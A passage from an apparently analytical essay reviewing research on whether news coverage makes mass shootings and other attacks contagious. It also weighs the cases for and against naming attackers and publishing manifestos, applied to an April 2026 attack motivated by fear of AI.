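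The answer also depends heavily on which shootings a researcher counts. Boyd and Molyneux (2020), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, used a model much like Towers's, but without assuming in advance how quickly the effect fades. They ran it on four American databases, with these results:

| Database | What it counts | Shootings | New shootings each one sets off | Of those, within 13 days |
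|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 3 or more people shot | 477 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 3 or more people shot | 262 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2019 | 4 or more people shot | 2,024 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mother Jones, 1999–2020 | 3 or more people killed, in public | 92 | 0.46 | 0.004 |

These figures fit contagion through the media badly, though Boyd and Molyneux read them as support for it. The short-term effect is practically zero in the Mother Jones list, which holds the massacres that get the most national coverage. It is largest in the Gun Violence Archive, which includes gang shootings and private quarrels that few people hear about outside the city where they happen.

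A more ordinary explanation is that the model assumes a baseline that never changes. In the Gun Violence Archive, shootings happen more than once a day in summer and less than once every two days in January, so the usual summer rise can look like contagion. If shootings become more frequent over ten years, the model also treats many of the later ones as triggered by the earlier ones. Four in ten of the Mother Jones shootings took place in the last five of the 21 years. Towers and colleagues avoided much of this problem by letting their baseline vary, so their estimate deserves more weight than the larger ones in the table.

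The newest study, *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026), examined whether the fate of one gunman influences the fate of the next. It covered 200 public mass shootings between 1966 and 2024. The gunman died at the scene in 128 of them and survived or got away in 72. A shooting whose gunman survived set off an average of 0.34 later shootings in which the gunman died, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.81. The averages for the other three combinations were much smaller. Diouane and Silver suggest that a surviving gunman stays in the news through the investigation and trial, which gives imitators longer to take an interest.

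If that were right, it would matter for the April 2026 attack, whose suspect survived and faces two prosecutions. But the model contains no measure of coverage, so the explanation is a guess, and the pattern it is meant to explain is also uncertain. The method allowed only ratios between zero and one, so every estimate had to be above zero even if the true effect was nil. Over the whole period, the model also fitted badly for shootings in which the gunman died. When Diouane and Silver analysed the years from 2000 separately, the ratio fell to 0.25 and the typical delay fell from 20 days to about four.

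### Does coverage drive the shootings?

Only a few researchers have measured news coverage and shootings together. In *The Contagion of Mass Shootings*, Fox, Sanders and colleagues (2021) looked at mass public shootings since 2000 and counted stories in more than a dozen newspapers, on several television news programmes and the Associated Press wire. Their model let shootings affect later coverage, coverage affect later shootings, and earlier shootings affect later ones directly.

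In a study led by the criminologist James Alan Fox, shootings caused a surge of coverage, mostly in the first three days, but coverage had little effect on the number of shootings that followed, at least in the short term. The results also seemed to rule out strong contagion from one shooting to the next by any route. Fox told The Trace that earlier studies had mistaken clustering for contagion because they never measured media attention, and that outside forces such as economic conditions can cause shootings to cluster.

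This study's sample, often criticized as small, is large enough to detect a large effect. In a companion article, the same team counted 89 public mass shootings between 2000 and 2018, according to the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA). By chance, about 15 pairs of those shootings would have fallen within 13 days of each other. With a branching ratio of 0.30 and Towers's average delay, there would have been nearly 40 pairs, a difference that should be visible. With a ratio of 0.12, the bottom of Towers's range, there would have been about 22, which is hard to tell from chance. The findings of Fox and colleagues are therefore evidence against a strong short-term effect, but they don't rule out a weak one.

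Lin, Fei and colleagues (2018) seem to have found the opposite in *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings*, which used 100 mass shootings between 1982 and 2018. For those since 2005, they calculated the number of online articles per day by counting the articles published between one shooting and the next and dividing by the number of days in the gap. Gaps were shorter when there were more articles per day, with a strong correlation of −0.70.

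Most of that correlation could come from dividing the number of articles by the number of days between shootings. Suppose every shooting produced exactly 100 articles, and the articles had no effect on anyone. A gap of 10 days would have 10 articles a day, and a gap of 100 days would have one. Heavy coverage would seem to bring the next shooting sooner, even though every shooting got the same coverage. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the growth of both online news and shootings over the period, but that does not fix the problem with the division. Their finding that shootings became more frequent is more solid. Shootings averaged one every four or five months over the whole period, and about one every two months by the end.

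### Using distant disasters to isolate the effect

Simply comparing coverage with later shootings can mislead in either direction. A tense political summer might increase both, or a crime wave might cause more mass shootings while pushing them off the evening news. Researchers need something that changes the amount of coverage but has no other connection with shootings.

Jetter and Walker (2018), in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings*, proposed using disasters to test whether coverage causes shootings. When a heatwave or wildfire somewhere in the world kills many people, an evening news programme has less time for shootings. An American planning a shooting is unlikely to change his mind because of a heatwave abroad. So if fewer shootings follow those days, the likely reason is the reduced coverage. Economists call a factor used this way an instrumental variable.

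They applied the idea to *ABC World News Tonight*, the most-watched evening news programme in the United States, from January 2013 to June 2016. They measured the share of each broadcast given to items with "shooter" or "shooting" in the headline, which averaged 3.7%. Their data on shootings covered the 912 incidents in the Gun Violence Archive in which at least four people were shot.

A direct comparison of coverage with shootings over the next week found no relationship. When Jetter and Walker used only the variation in coverage caused by disasters, each extra percentage point of coverage led to 0.83 more mass shootings in the following week. The effect appeared after about four days and disappeared after about 12. Coverage did not predict shootings in the week before it, which supports a causal interpretation. Jetter and Walker calculate that average coverage would explain 55% of mass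 shootings in the period.

The size of this effect is hard to believe. On 2 December 2015, the day of a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, items about shootings filled 96% of the programme. At 0.83 shootings per percentage point, about 79 extra mass shootings should have followed within a week. The most on any single day in the whole period was six. A linear relationship shouldn't be expected to hold that far from average coverage, but the 55% figure is also based on assuming that it holds down to no coverage at all.

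The estimate also relies on a few unusual days. When Jetter and Walker removed the four days with the most disaster deaths, the effect stayed about the same size, but the link between disasters and coverage became too weak to meet the usual standard for this method. A search for "shooting" in headlines would also have picked up police shootings, which were prominent in the news in those years.

The published version, *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (Jetter and Walker, 2022), fixed some of this. It covers 2006 to 2017 and mass killings rather than all incidents with four people shot. The instrument is 158 disasters, mostly earthquakes, in countries where at least 50,000 American emigrants live. Jetter and Walker also removed irrelevant headlines by hand. They still found that coverage led to more shootings, and the effect was again large and lasted three to four weeks. According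 to the abstract, a typical increase in coverage (one standard deviation) raised the number of shootings by 73% of its own standard deviation.

The later paper also tested why coverage might have this effect. Coverage did not increase murders in general, so it seems to have influenced would-be mass shooters in particular. Shootings were more likely on and after the anniversaries of infamous ones, which suggests copying. They were no less likely on days when events such as the Super Bowl or the Academy Awards would compete for airtime. Jetter and Walker take this as evidence against fame as the main motive, but it is weak evidence, because someone who expects to be famous for years may not care what else is on the news that night.

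The two studies differ somewhat in what they measured. Fox's team looked at a small number of notorious public shootings and at all the ordinary rises and falls in coverage. Jetter and Walker counted many more killings, including some in private homes, and used only the drops in coverage that occurred when a disaster displaced it. Both could be right if coverage has a small effect that Fox's team could not detect in their sample and that the disaster method exaggerates. That is probably the most reasonable reading, though the true effect might be zero.

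None of these studies examined the content of the coverage. A two-minute item counts the same whether it showed the gunman's face or the victims' families. Jetter and Walker advise journalists to report less on mass shootings, and their results cannot support more specific advice.

### Copying that takes years

All of these models measure effects within days or weeks, but imitation may take much longer. Research by Adam Lankford and J. R. Silva, reviewed by Diouane and Silver, matched copycat mass shooters with the earlier killers they took as role models. Nearly 80% of the copycats attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. Similarly, Haynes's journalism thesis, *No Name, No Face, No Nothing* (2022), cites a count of at least 74 attacks or threats whose perpetrators named the 1999 Columbine school shooting as an inspiration.

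A statistical model of timing will almost never detect this kind of influence, because after eight years it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which earlier attack mattered. The evidence comes from what the copycats said and wrote, which is good evidence that some attackers had an earlier attacker in mind but cannot show whether they would have attacked anyway. It is also unclear how much the news is to blame, because someone who becomes interested in a killer years later can read about him on an encyclopedia page or a fan forum. Fox and colleagues suggest, in a passage that Haynes quotes, that endless public worry and argument about shootings may do more harm over time than the initial reports.

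A few months without another attack after the one in April 2026 would therefore be evidence only against the short-term contagion that Towers and colleagues proposed. It would not prove that the coverage did no harm.

### Would a news blackout prevent a third of shootings?

Advocates of restraint often use this research to estimate how much violence less coverage would prevent. In the CJR article, the psychologist Jennifer Johnston used Towers's result to argue that ending national coverage of mass shootings would cut them by a third and save hundreds of lives a year.

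If each attack sets off an average of 0.30 others, then earlier attacks set off about 30% of the attacks in a long series. Towers described the result to The Trace in the same way, as a fraction of 20 to 30 percent. A blackout that stopped all contagion would prevent about 30 of every 100 attacks, and the other 70 would still happen.

Basing a policy on that calculation requires several more assumptions. The clustering has to come from contagion, not a shared cause such as a hot summer. The ratio has to be close to 0.30, but repeating the calculation with the ends of Towers's interval gives results from 12% to 56%. The contagion has to travel only through national news, not through local news, social media or friends. The blackout has to work even though people would still post about every massacre within minutes, and it has to prevent attacks rather than delay them.

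If any of these assumptions is partly wrong, the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose that half the clustering came from shared causes, so that the real branching ratio was 0.15, and that half of the remaining contagion travelled by other routes. A perfect blackout would then prevent about 8% of attacks. Nobody has measured either share, so 8% is no better an estimate than a third, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

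The claim about lives is wrong even if one accepts its assumptions. By the count that Diouane and Silver use, public mass shootings killed 966 people between 2000 and September 2024, or about 39 a year, and a third of that is 13. The larger set of shootings in Jetter and Walker's first paper killed about 320 people a year, and a third of that is a little over 100. But most of those incidents killed fewer than four people, and Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion for such shootings.

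Thirteen lives a year would still be worth saving. But ending national coverage entirely would leave voters knowing less about gun deaths and police failures, and the evidence that it would save anyone is weak.

### Terrorism and hijacking

Attackers with a political cause may respond to coverage more than other killers do, because publicity helps the cause as well as the person. *The effect of media attention on terrorism* (Jetter, 2017) compared *New York Times* coverage of terrorism with later attacks in the same country, using data on 61,132 attack days in 201 countries. It used natural disasters in the United States to separate the effect of coverage from other causes, as Jetter and Walker later did for shootings, and found that more coverage encouraged further attacks.

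This is the closest available evidence on coverage of political violence, and it suggests that the concern is reasonable, but the size of the effect cannot be applied to violence motivated by fears of AI. Organised groups commit much of the world's terrorism, and a group that gets attention this week can attack again next week with the same people and weapons. Publicity also brings it money and recruits. The suspect in the April 2026 attack had no known organisation behind him and has been in jail since that morning, so coverage could cause more attacks only by influencing strangers, which is much harder.

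The method is also less reliable here than for shootings. A lone gunman in Ohio probably ignores an earthquake in Japan, but a group trying to influence the American government might well hold back while Washington is dealing with a hurricane, even if newspaper coverage had no effect on its decisions.

Research on hijacking suggests that the outcome of an attack matters as well as the attention it gets. In *The contagiousness of aircraft hijacking* (1986), the sociologist Robert Holden studied the wave of hijackings between 1968 and 1972. Successful hijackings in the United States led to more attempts, while failed ones had no detectable effect. This makes sense if would-be hijackers were mainly learning whether the crime worked. They heard about the failures too, so news of a hijacking was not enough by itself to prompt more attempts.

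However, success and coverage are hard to separate. A hijacking that reaches Havana makes a longer and better news story than one that ends with an arrest on the runway. Lax security might also have caused both the successes and the further attempts. Success would also be harder to define for someone who attacks an AI executive to stop AI than for a hijacker who wants to reach another country.

Still, if Holden's result applies at all, the April 2026 attack is somewhat less likely to inspire others, because it ended in an arrest and did not stop OpenAI. The killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive is a more worrying precedent because it succeeded.

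### What a year of AI attacks could show

There are far too few attacks motivated by fear of AI to test for contagion with Towers's method. If the number grew to five a year, could a researcher tell whether they were contagious?

If five attacks happened at random over a year, with no influence on each other, the expected number in any 13-day period would be 5 × 13/365, or about 0.18. That is also the expected number in the 13 days after each attack, so about one attack a year (5 × 0.18 = 0.9) would follow another within 13 days by chance.

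If contagion were as strong as Towers and colleagues estimated, each attack would set off an average of 0.30 others, and about 63% of those, or 0.19, would come within 13 days. Five attacks would therefore add about 0.9 close pairs, bringing the expected total to about two a year.

It is almost impossible to tell from one year's count of close pairs of attacks whether contagion is occurring. Without contagion, a year would still bring two or more close pairs about 23% of the time, and with contagion at full strength, it would bring one or none about 46% of the time. The dates alone would therefore not support a newspaper that reported two attacks in a fortnight as a wave of copycats, or an industry critic who pointed to a year with no close pairs and said that coverage was harmless.

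At this pace, researchers would need eight to ten years of data to have a good chance of detecting the difference. When attacks are this rare, a branching ratio of 0.30 roughly doubles the risk for a fortnight, so it can be detected much sooner than a 13% rise like the one that follows celebrity suicides. But the calculation assumes that the underlying rate stays at five a year for the whole decade. If fear of AI or hostility to AI companies rose in the meantime, attacks would cluster in the later years even if news coverage had no effect.

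The researcher would also have to decide which incidents to include, and there are so few that each decision could change the answer. For example, counting the man in Anthropic's lobby as an attacker would create a close pair with the attack on Altman's home.

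## Should the attacker be named and shown?

The statistical studies measure only the amount of news coverage, so they don't help an editor decide whether to print an attacker's name or face. People who want editors to omit both rely mainly on the fact that some attackers have said they wanted to be famous.

### The case for leaving out names and faces

In *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else* (2017), the criminologists Lankford and Madfis ask news organisations to stop publishing the names and photographs of mass shooters, including past ones, and to report everything else in as much detail as they like. The proposal has two exceptions. News organisations may publish a suspect's name and face while the suspect is on the run and the police need the public's help. They may also run a picture or video with real news value if they blur the attacker's face.

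Like Meindl and colleagues, Lankford and Madfis argue that publicity rewards attackers who want fame and encourages them to kill more people. Condemning attackers does not take the reward away, because some would rather be infamous than unknown. Readers lose little when reporters leave out an attacker's name and face, since neither explains the attack or helps anyone prevent the next one. Other facts about an attacker's life do help researchers, and they help relatives and friends recognise warning signs in someone else. Lankford and Madfis therefore think that earlier campaigns went too far in asking reporters to turn from the attacker to the victims.

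They also point out that the press already withholds things its audience would like to see. American sports broadcasters refuse to show fans who run onto the field, although more than 70% of respondents to one online poll wanted them to. Most outlets do not name people who report a sexual assault, even in famous cases. Canadian law protects the identity of accused minors. After a 17-year-old allegedly killed four people in La Loche, Saskatchewan, in 2016, a national newspaper published a minute-by-minute reconstruction that described the bullying he had suffered but did not include his name or face. The case shows that detailed reporting is possible under such a rule, but it is not evidence that the rule prevents attacks, because the rule's purpose is to protect young defendants.

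### How many attackers want fame?

Lankford (2016), in *Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters*, searched notes, videos, official reports and earlier research for shooters who had said or written that they wanted to be famous. He found 24 between 1966 and 2015, of whom 18 attacked in the United States. He did not count attackers who left a manifesto, staged the attack dramatically or claimed to fight for a cause unless they had also expressed a wish for fame.

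Lankford then compared the 18 American fame-seekers with 201 other American shooters. The fame-seekers killed an average of 7.2 people per attack, compared with 3.0 for the others, and wounded 8.0, compared with 3.9. Their average age was 20, compared with 35. Meindl and colleagues take their figures for deaths and age from this comparison.

The difference in age is solid, but the difference in deaths is less certain. A few very deadly attacks pull up the average for the 18, and their death tolls vary far more than those of the comparison group. Under a test that allows for this, the gap could be anywhere from roughly zero to almost nine deaths. The search may also have favoured deadly cases, because police and reporters investigate someone who killed 30 people much more thoroughly than someone who killed two, and so are more likely to find a remark about fame.

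Later counts used looser standards and found more fame-seekers. *Study finds fame-seeking mass shooters tend to receive more media attention* (Dolan, 2019) describes work by Jason Silva and Emily Greene-Colozzi, who identified 45 fame-seekers among 308 American mass shooters between 1966 and 2018, or about 15%. Their evidence included police documents and online profiles as well as the attackers' own statements. The *New York Times* mentioned 96% of the fame-seekers at least once, compared with 74% of the others.

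Silva concludes that the media reinforce these attackers' motives. But part of the gap in coverage must come from the number of victims, which attracts coverage whatever the attacker wanted. *The Newsworthiness of Mass Public Shootings* (Fox, Gerdes and colleagues, 2021) found that the Associated Press ran many more stories about shootings with high casualties, shootings at schools, places of worship or government buildings, and shootings by younger attackers. A young man who wants attention and chooses his target accordingly is therefore likely to get it. According to PsyPost (2023), a psychology news site, another team found that fame-seekers' attacks were about three times as surprising as other attacks, based on features such as the target group and location. That team measured fame by daily visits to Wikipedia pages about the shootings. Omitting a name might do little to reduce that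 kind of fame, because people can look up a massacre without knowing who committed it.

Fame-seeking seems most common among the deadliest attackers. Lankford and Silver (2020), in *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?*, examined the 34 American public shootings since 1966 that killed at least eight people. They found explicit evidence that the attacker wanted fame or attention in 4 of the 16 before 2010 and in 10 of the 18 from 2010 to August 2019. But they counted any public statement about the attack meant for a wide audience as evidence, and the internet has made such statements much easier to publish. They reply that a social media post is simply the modern equivalent of a handwritten manifesto, though an attacker in 1975 had to persuade a newspaper to print his words to reach the public.

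*Do the Media Unintentionally Make Mass Killers Into Celebrities?* (Lankford, 2018) measures the publicity these people receive using a company's estimates of what media mentions would cost as advertising. By March 2017, the attackers in seven mass killings between 2013 and 2016 had received coverage worth a total of about $75 million. They averaged $481,000 each per month since their attacks, about twice the average for 256 leading professional athletes and slightly less than the average for 350 film and television stars.

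Lankford chose these killings mostly for their high death tolls or the controversy around them, so they do not represent mass killers in general. More than half of the $75 million went to one man, the younger of the two Boston Marathon bombers. In the month of his attack, the gunman at an Oregon community college ranked only 253rd of 607 when listed with the celebrities. The company also counted only stories that mentioned the person's name, so if every outlet had left the names out, the total would have fallen to zero even if the coverage had been just as long and lurid.

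### The campaigns

Tom and Caren Teves founded the best-known campaign, No Notoriety, after a gunman killed their son Alex at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. They had spent the days after his death watching the gunman's picture on television. Haynes reports that the campaign asks journalists to use an attacker's name no more than once in a story and never in the headline, to limit pictures, and not to publish the attacker's self-serving statements. It also asks them to give more prominence to the names and faces of victims.

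A police training centre at Texas State University runs a similar campaign called Don't Name Them. The centre's director, J. Pete Blair, told Haynes that the aim was not to make attackers "unnameable like Voldemort". He compares fame to the cash in a convenience store. Robberies that once brought in thousands of dollars became much less rewarding when shops kept little money in the till, and he expects attacks to become less rewarding if they bring little attention.

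In March 2019, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced that she would never say his name. She became the most prominent supporter of not naming attackers. According to Nieman Reports (2019), Harvard's journalism magazine, a study of 6,337 stories about the attack found that only 14% of American publications named him. American outlets may find such restraint easier when the attack is abroad and no local court is hearing the case.

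Ardern's refusal is also easier to defend than a newspaper's, because a prime minister who won't say a name keeps nothing from the public as long as the courts and the press remain free to publish it. When American sheriffs began to refuse too, Erik Wemple, then a media critic at the *Washington Post*, thought officials could decline to name an attacker but should not tell journalists to do the same.

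### The case for naming

Publishing the name of someone facing charges is part of open justice. If the police could hold a person without anyone learning who it was, nobody outside could offer an alibi, check the court file or ask why the charges were so heavy. Advocates of omission can point out that the name would still be in the court record, but few people read court records, and most rely on reporters to tell them what is there. The comparison with sexual assault is also weaker here, because in those cases the press withholds the accuser's name and usually publishes the defendant's.

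Withholding the name also leaves room for rumour. After the 2015 college shooting in Oregon, right-wing websites called the gunman a Muslim or a sympathiser of Islamic State, although he had described himself as not religious. Lankford and Madfis's proposal partly deals with this, since reporters could still publish his actual beliefs. It helps less when people online accuse an innocent person. After the Boston Marathon bombing, Reddit users wrongly accused a missing student, and the accusation collapsed only when the real suspects were named.

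Reporters who investigate attackers have also exposed failures by the authorities. The man who killed churchgoers in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017 should not have been able to buy a gun, because an Air Force court had convicted him of domestic violence. Journalists looking into his past revealed that the Air Force had never sent the conviction to the FBI's database. They needed his name to discover this, though they could have published it without naming him. *USA Today* warned in an editorial that the campaigns could give officials an excuse to withhold information. The proposal is therefore safe only if police keep giving names to reporters, whatever the reporters decide to print.

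Trials are harder to cover without a name. Denver7, a Colorado television station, decided after the Aurora shooting to show the gunman as little as possible, then had to work out how to report his trial. Mitchell Byars, a crime reporter in Boulder, told Haynes that avoiding direct references can "mythicize" an attack, especially if people never hear about the consequences in court. Nobody has tested that idea, but anonymity does not prevent fame. The Unabomber was famous for years before anyone identified him, because the press could use a name based on the FBI's label for the case.

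Many critics also think the proposal comes too late, because names spread online even if newspapers withhold them. In *Examining the role of media coverage after mass shootings* (Marshall, 2022), Elizabeth Skewes, a media researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, says that blaming traditional outlets for imitation seems almost naive when attackers find inspiration on social media. Lankford and Madfis expect names to leak, but reply that fame-seekers want their faces everywhere and regard attention from major outlets as proof that they have succeeded. Their evidence comes from attackers up to about 2016. An attacker who cares mostly about the admiration of an online forum would lose much less if major outlets ignored him, and no one has counted how many attackers now think that way.

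### What omission could prevent

Nobody has directly tested whether leaving out attackers' names reduces attacks, and Lankford and Madfis admit that they cannot predict how many attackers this would deter.

Lankford's figures give a rough idea of how many deaths omitting attackers' names and images might prevent. Fame-seekers were 18 of his 219 American shooters (8%), but they killed about 130 of the 741 people who died (18%). If omission had dissuaded all of them, it would have prevented about 18% of the deaths. If it had dissuaded one in four, and their attacks were typical of the group, the figure would be about 4%. His strict standard misses some fame-seekers, so the true limit may be higher, but some of the 18 would probably have attacked even without the prospect of fame.

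Bereaved families also disagree about whether to leave out attackers' names and photographs. Tom Sullivan, a Colorado state legislator whose son also died in Aurora, doubts that later attackers get the idea from earlier ones. He thinks photographs make people stop and read. He wants the public to see the faces of those who share responsibility, such as the parents who gave a gun to the boy who killed four students at a Michigan school in 2021.

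Reporters have more reason to publish an attacker's name than their photograph, because a name lets others check the case, while a photograph rarely adds anything once the suspect is in custody. In an interview with The Journalist's Resource, a website for reporters, Lankford said that nobody looks at a picture of a mass shooter and learns how to stop the next one. The evidence that omitting either one saves lives is thin, but it is enough to justify leaving out the photograph, because the public loses so little without it.

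### What newsrooms do

Journalists have been less convinced than criminologists. In 2017 Nicole Dahmen and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American journalists, who largely supported covering perpetrators and were ambivalent about whether coverage produces copycats. Even so, coverage has paid more attention to victims since the Columbine school shooting in 1999. Skewes found that reports of the 1966 shooting at the University of Texas dwelt on the gunman and said little about the victims beyond their names, ages and medical condition.

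Many newsrooms now restrict names and pictures without banning them, as Haynes and Nieman Reports describe:

| Newsroom | The attacker's name | The attacker's picture |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | Publishes it | Sometimes, but never holding a weapon |
| 9News, Denver | Uses it on the first day, then cuts back, often to one mention | Shows it when an adult suspect first appears in court |
| Denver7 | Uses it with care in trial coverage | Does not use it as background footage |
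| *Daily Camera*, Boulder | Gives it in every story about the court case | Uses a police or courtroom photograph with those stories |
| *Hartford Courant*, on the Sandy Hook gunman's journals | Put it in the headline | Led with the school's sign instead |

Kyle Clark, an anchor at 9News, says the name matters most at the start, when people who know the suspect may come forward with information. NPR, the American public radio network, told its staff they need not keep repeating a name. One of its segments on the 2017 Las Vegas shooting covered how the gunman had modified his rifles but did not name him, because his name had no bearing on whether the modification should be legal.

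News outlets can abandon restraint when covering a big story. The journalism professor Amanda Crawford examined coverage of a 2024 shooting at a Georgia high school for which prosecutors had charged a 14-year-old as an adult. About a month after the shooting, a search of a news database for his name and the school's returned more than 4,000 items. A *Washington Post* investigation into missed warnings, which Crawford praises, used his name nearly 100 times. The database count shows that years of campaigning for restraint had not created a general rule, but without a count from an earlier case, it can't show whether the press had become worse. Crawford suggests that where a story needs the name, reporters should give it once, well below the opening, without a photograph.

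There is a little evidence against some editors' fear that such restraint will lose them readers. In an experiment that Nieman Reports describes, 56% of people read past the first paragraph of a story about a school shooter, compared with 73% for a story about someone who had stopped one. Only 52% read past the first paragraph of a story about a victim, so focusing on victims instead of the killer may not hold readers any better.

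### The rights of an accused person

The campaigns are mainly about perpetrators whose guilt is not in doubt. Lankford and Madfis note that nearly half of active shooters in the United States kill themselves or are killed by police during their attacks, and few of the others escape. But when a suspect has pleaded not guilty, fairness to him is a reason for care, whether or not the coverage would inspire imitators.

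Publishing a suspect's name can both help and harm him. It protects him against secret detention and may reach a witness who can help the defence. But it also links him to the accusation in every online search, perhaps for life, even if a jury acquits him. Publishing his photograph does him little good and can damage his case, since a witness who has seen it on the news may later recognise him from the coverage rather than from the scene. The judge in the Christchurch case ordered the media to blur the accused man's face in court to protect the fairness of the trial, not to deny him fame. Some outlets that obeyed also ran older pictures that showed his face clearly, which defeated the purpose.

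Accurate reporting can help an accused person more than withholding their name. It involves attributing every allegation to whoever made it, writing "the accused" instead of "the attacker", and giving the defence's account as much prominence as the charges. It also involves updating old stories when the case ends. If a newsroom reports an arrest on its front page but never reports the acquittal, it misleads people who later search for the name.

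### Did the April 2026 accused want fame?

The accused's age is weak evidence of his motive. He was 20 when he was arrested, the average age of the American fame-seekers in Lankford's study. If ages in Lankford's two groups followed bell curves, 20-year-olds would be about four times as common among fame-seekers as among the others. But because fame-seekers are a small minority, only about one in four 20-year-olds in the whole sample would be one. The comparison is also loose because the April 2026 attack was not a shooting and injured nobody.

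There is no public evidence that the accused wanted personal fame. The document and email that prosecutors describe suggest that he wanted to spread a cause. He would not count as a fame-seeker by Lankford's 2016 standard, which requires that the attacker expressed the wish himself. Four years later, Lankford and Silver counted a statement about the attack intended for a wide audience as explicit evidence of seeking fame or attention. A reporter who reads that most of the deadliest recent shooters were "seeking fame or attention" should therefore not assume that the accused wanted to be a celebrity.

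Lankford and Silver note that some attackers with a cause also want glory for themselves, but leaving out a name would affect the two motives differently. For someone who wants personal fame, the name and face are the reward. Omitting them now would barely reduce the accused's fame, because national and local outlets have already published both. It could only influence a later attacker who had noticed that people who attack AI companies do not become famous, and that would require most major outlets to omit names and faces consistently.

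If an attacker mainly wants to inspire others, how reporters handle his text and describe his motive matters more than whether they name him. Naming him might still help him a little, because sympathisers find it easier to admire and rally around a person than an unsigned argument. But they could also rally around someone known only by a nickname.

Leaving out an attacker's name and picture might have no effect on someone in the condition the defence describes. Lankford and Madfis argue that incentives can deter people who are not fully rational, and that is probably true of many troubled young men who spend months imagining their own fame. It is much less clear for a person in acute psychosis, whose reasons may have little to do with news coverage. If the defence is right, the accused's illness is a reason for restraint mainly because publicity could harm him afterwards.

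Diversion makes that concern more concrete. If the defence later sought it and he completed treatment, California law would treat the arrest for most purposes as if it had never happened, but the federal charges would be unaffected. News archives would still connect his name with attempted murder. Publicity can also help a defendant when it presents him as more than the charge. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, has not tried to keep him out of the news. Speaking to reporters in July, she used his first name and described him as "a young 20-year-old man who got lost", according to ABC7 San Francisco.

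A court reporter covering the case has good reason to give the name once, below the opening paragraphs and with no photograph, because anyone following the two separate prosecutions needs it to find the court files. Podcasters, commentators and AI safety researchers seldom need the name. They can say "the man accused of the April 2026 attack" instead, as long as they also report the facts that prevent rumours, such as PauseAI's statement that he had no role in the organisation.

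The search for a possible accomplice, which Maxwell reported in June, is a harder case because it resembles the exception that Lankford and Madfis make for suspects at large. They had in mind people like the Washington snipers of 2002, whom police caught after the media broadcast their names and a description of their car. The San Francisco police did not know who the young woman was, and the public evidence against her was thin. If the police asked for help finding her, a newsroom could publish their description and say that the police wanted to question her. Publishing a name that amateur investigators had suggested online would risk accusing an innocent person.

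## Should a manifesto be published, quoted or summarised?

A manifesto is a text that an attacker leaves to explain the act or to recruit others. An attacker who wants to spread a cause may attack mainly to get the manifesto published, which is a strong reason for editors to refuse. The Unabomber case is the strongest argument against refusing, because the FBI identified the bomber after two newspapers published his essay in full.

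### How publication caught the Unabomber

By 1995 the Unabomber had killed three people and injured 23 others over 17 years. More than 20,000 tips had not led the FBI to a good suspect. That June he sent the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* an essay of about 35,000 words against modern technology. He promised to stop killing if one of them printed it in full within 90 days, and threatened to send another bomb if neither did. On 19 September, a few days before the deadline, the *Post* printed it as an eight-page supplement in all 850,000 copies, and the two papers shared the cost. The attorney general and the director of the FBI had recommended publication, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript*.

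The publishers mainly wanted to prevent another death. Arthur Sulzberger of the *New York Times* reasoned that if the killing went on anyway, the papers would have lost only the cost of newsprint. The FBI was more interested in finding the author. According to HSToday's *How the Unabomber's Writings Helped Lead Investigators to His Door*, its agents thought a man who wrote so passionately had probably held these beliefs all his life, so somebody would recognise them. The head of the task force said earlier newspaper excerpts had already improved the quality of tips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Praises Newspapers for Printing Unabomber's Tract* (1995).

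The FBI says thousands of people suggested suspects after the essay appeared, and a tip from the bomber's brother stood out. The brother and his wife had read parts of the essay online at a college library, according to Poynter (2015), a journalism institute. Their lawyer gave the FBI a 23-page essay that the suspect had written in 1971, and the agent who read it immediately saw similarities to the published one. Agents arrested the suspect in April 1996.

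Many people in journalism thought the papers had been wrong to publish. Stephen Isaacs, who taught ethics at Columbia University's journalism school, said newspapers do not exist to catch murderers. John Seigenthaler, a former newspaper publisher, supported the editors but did not think helping to catch a killer would have been reason enough without the threat. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FBI said it counseled papers on publishing Unabomber's manifesto* (1995) reported that the *Post*'s executive editor said publishing was not a journalistic decision at all. The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy called the decision "a gross mistake" and predicted that it would not stop the bombings. No more bombs arrived before the arrest, but agents found a finished one in the bomber's cabin, so his promise to stop was a poor reason to publish.

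The stronger reason to publish was the chance of identifying the author, and that depended on circumstances that rarely occur together. He was unknown and still dangerous, the police had asked for publication, and the text was long and distinctive enough for a relative to recognise. None of this was true of the April 2026 attack. Police arrested the accused within about two hours, and the document they found on him had his name on it.

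Even in 1995, the papers might have been able to print less. The brother read only parts of the essay, and excerpts were already producing better tips. But nobody could have known which passage a relative would recognise, so it made sense to print all of it.

### The essay's later readers

When the essay appeared, the author Kirkpatrick Sale wrote that only the most dedicated readers would stay awake past the opening. He may have been right about most people, but a manifesto can do harm even if very few people read it. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT, 2022), a research foundation, reports that the far-right terrorist who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 copied parts of the essay, as did the man who killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022.

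In 2011 a Mexican group took up the Unabomber's cause and began sending bombs to scientists, Sean Fleming of the University of Cambridge told UnHerd. The group later claimed 48 attacks, including the killing of a nanotechnology researcher, according to *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026). Lubrano studies anti-technology extremism, which generally holds that technology threatens humanity's security and should be eradicated.

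Lubrano also describes an arrest in Rome on 3 April 2026, a week before the attack on Altman's home. Police accused a 26-year-old of preparing acts of terrorism inspired by the Unabomber. He allegedly ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and used it to encourage attacks on major institutions and spread instructions for making weapons. No public evidence connects him with the accused in San Francisco.

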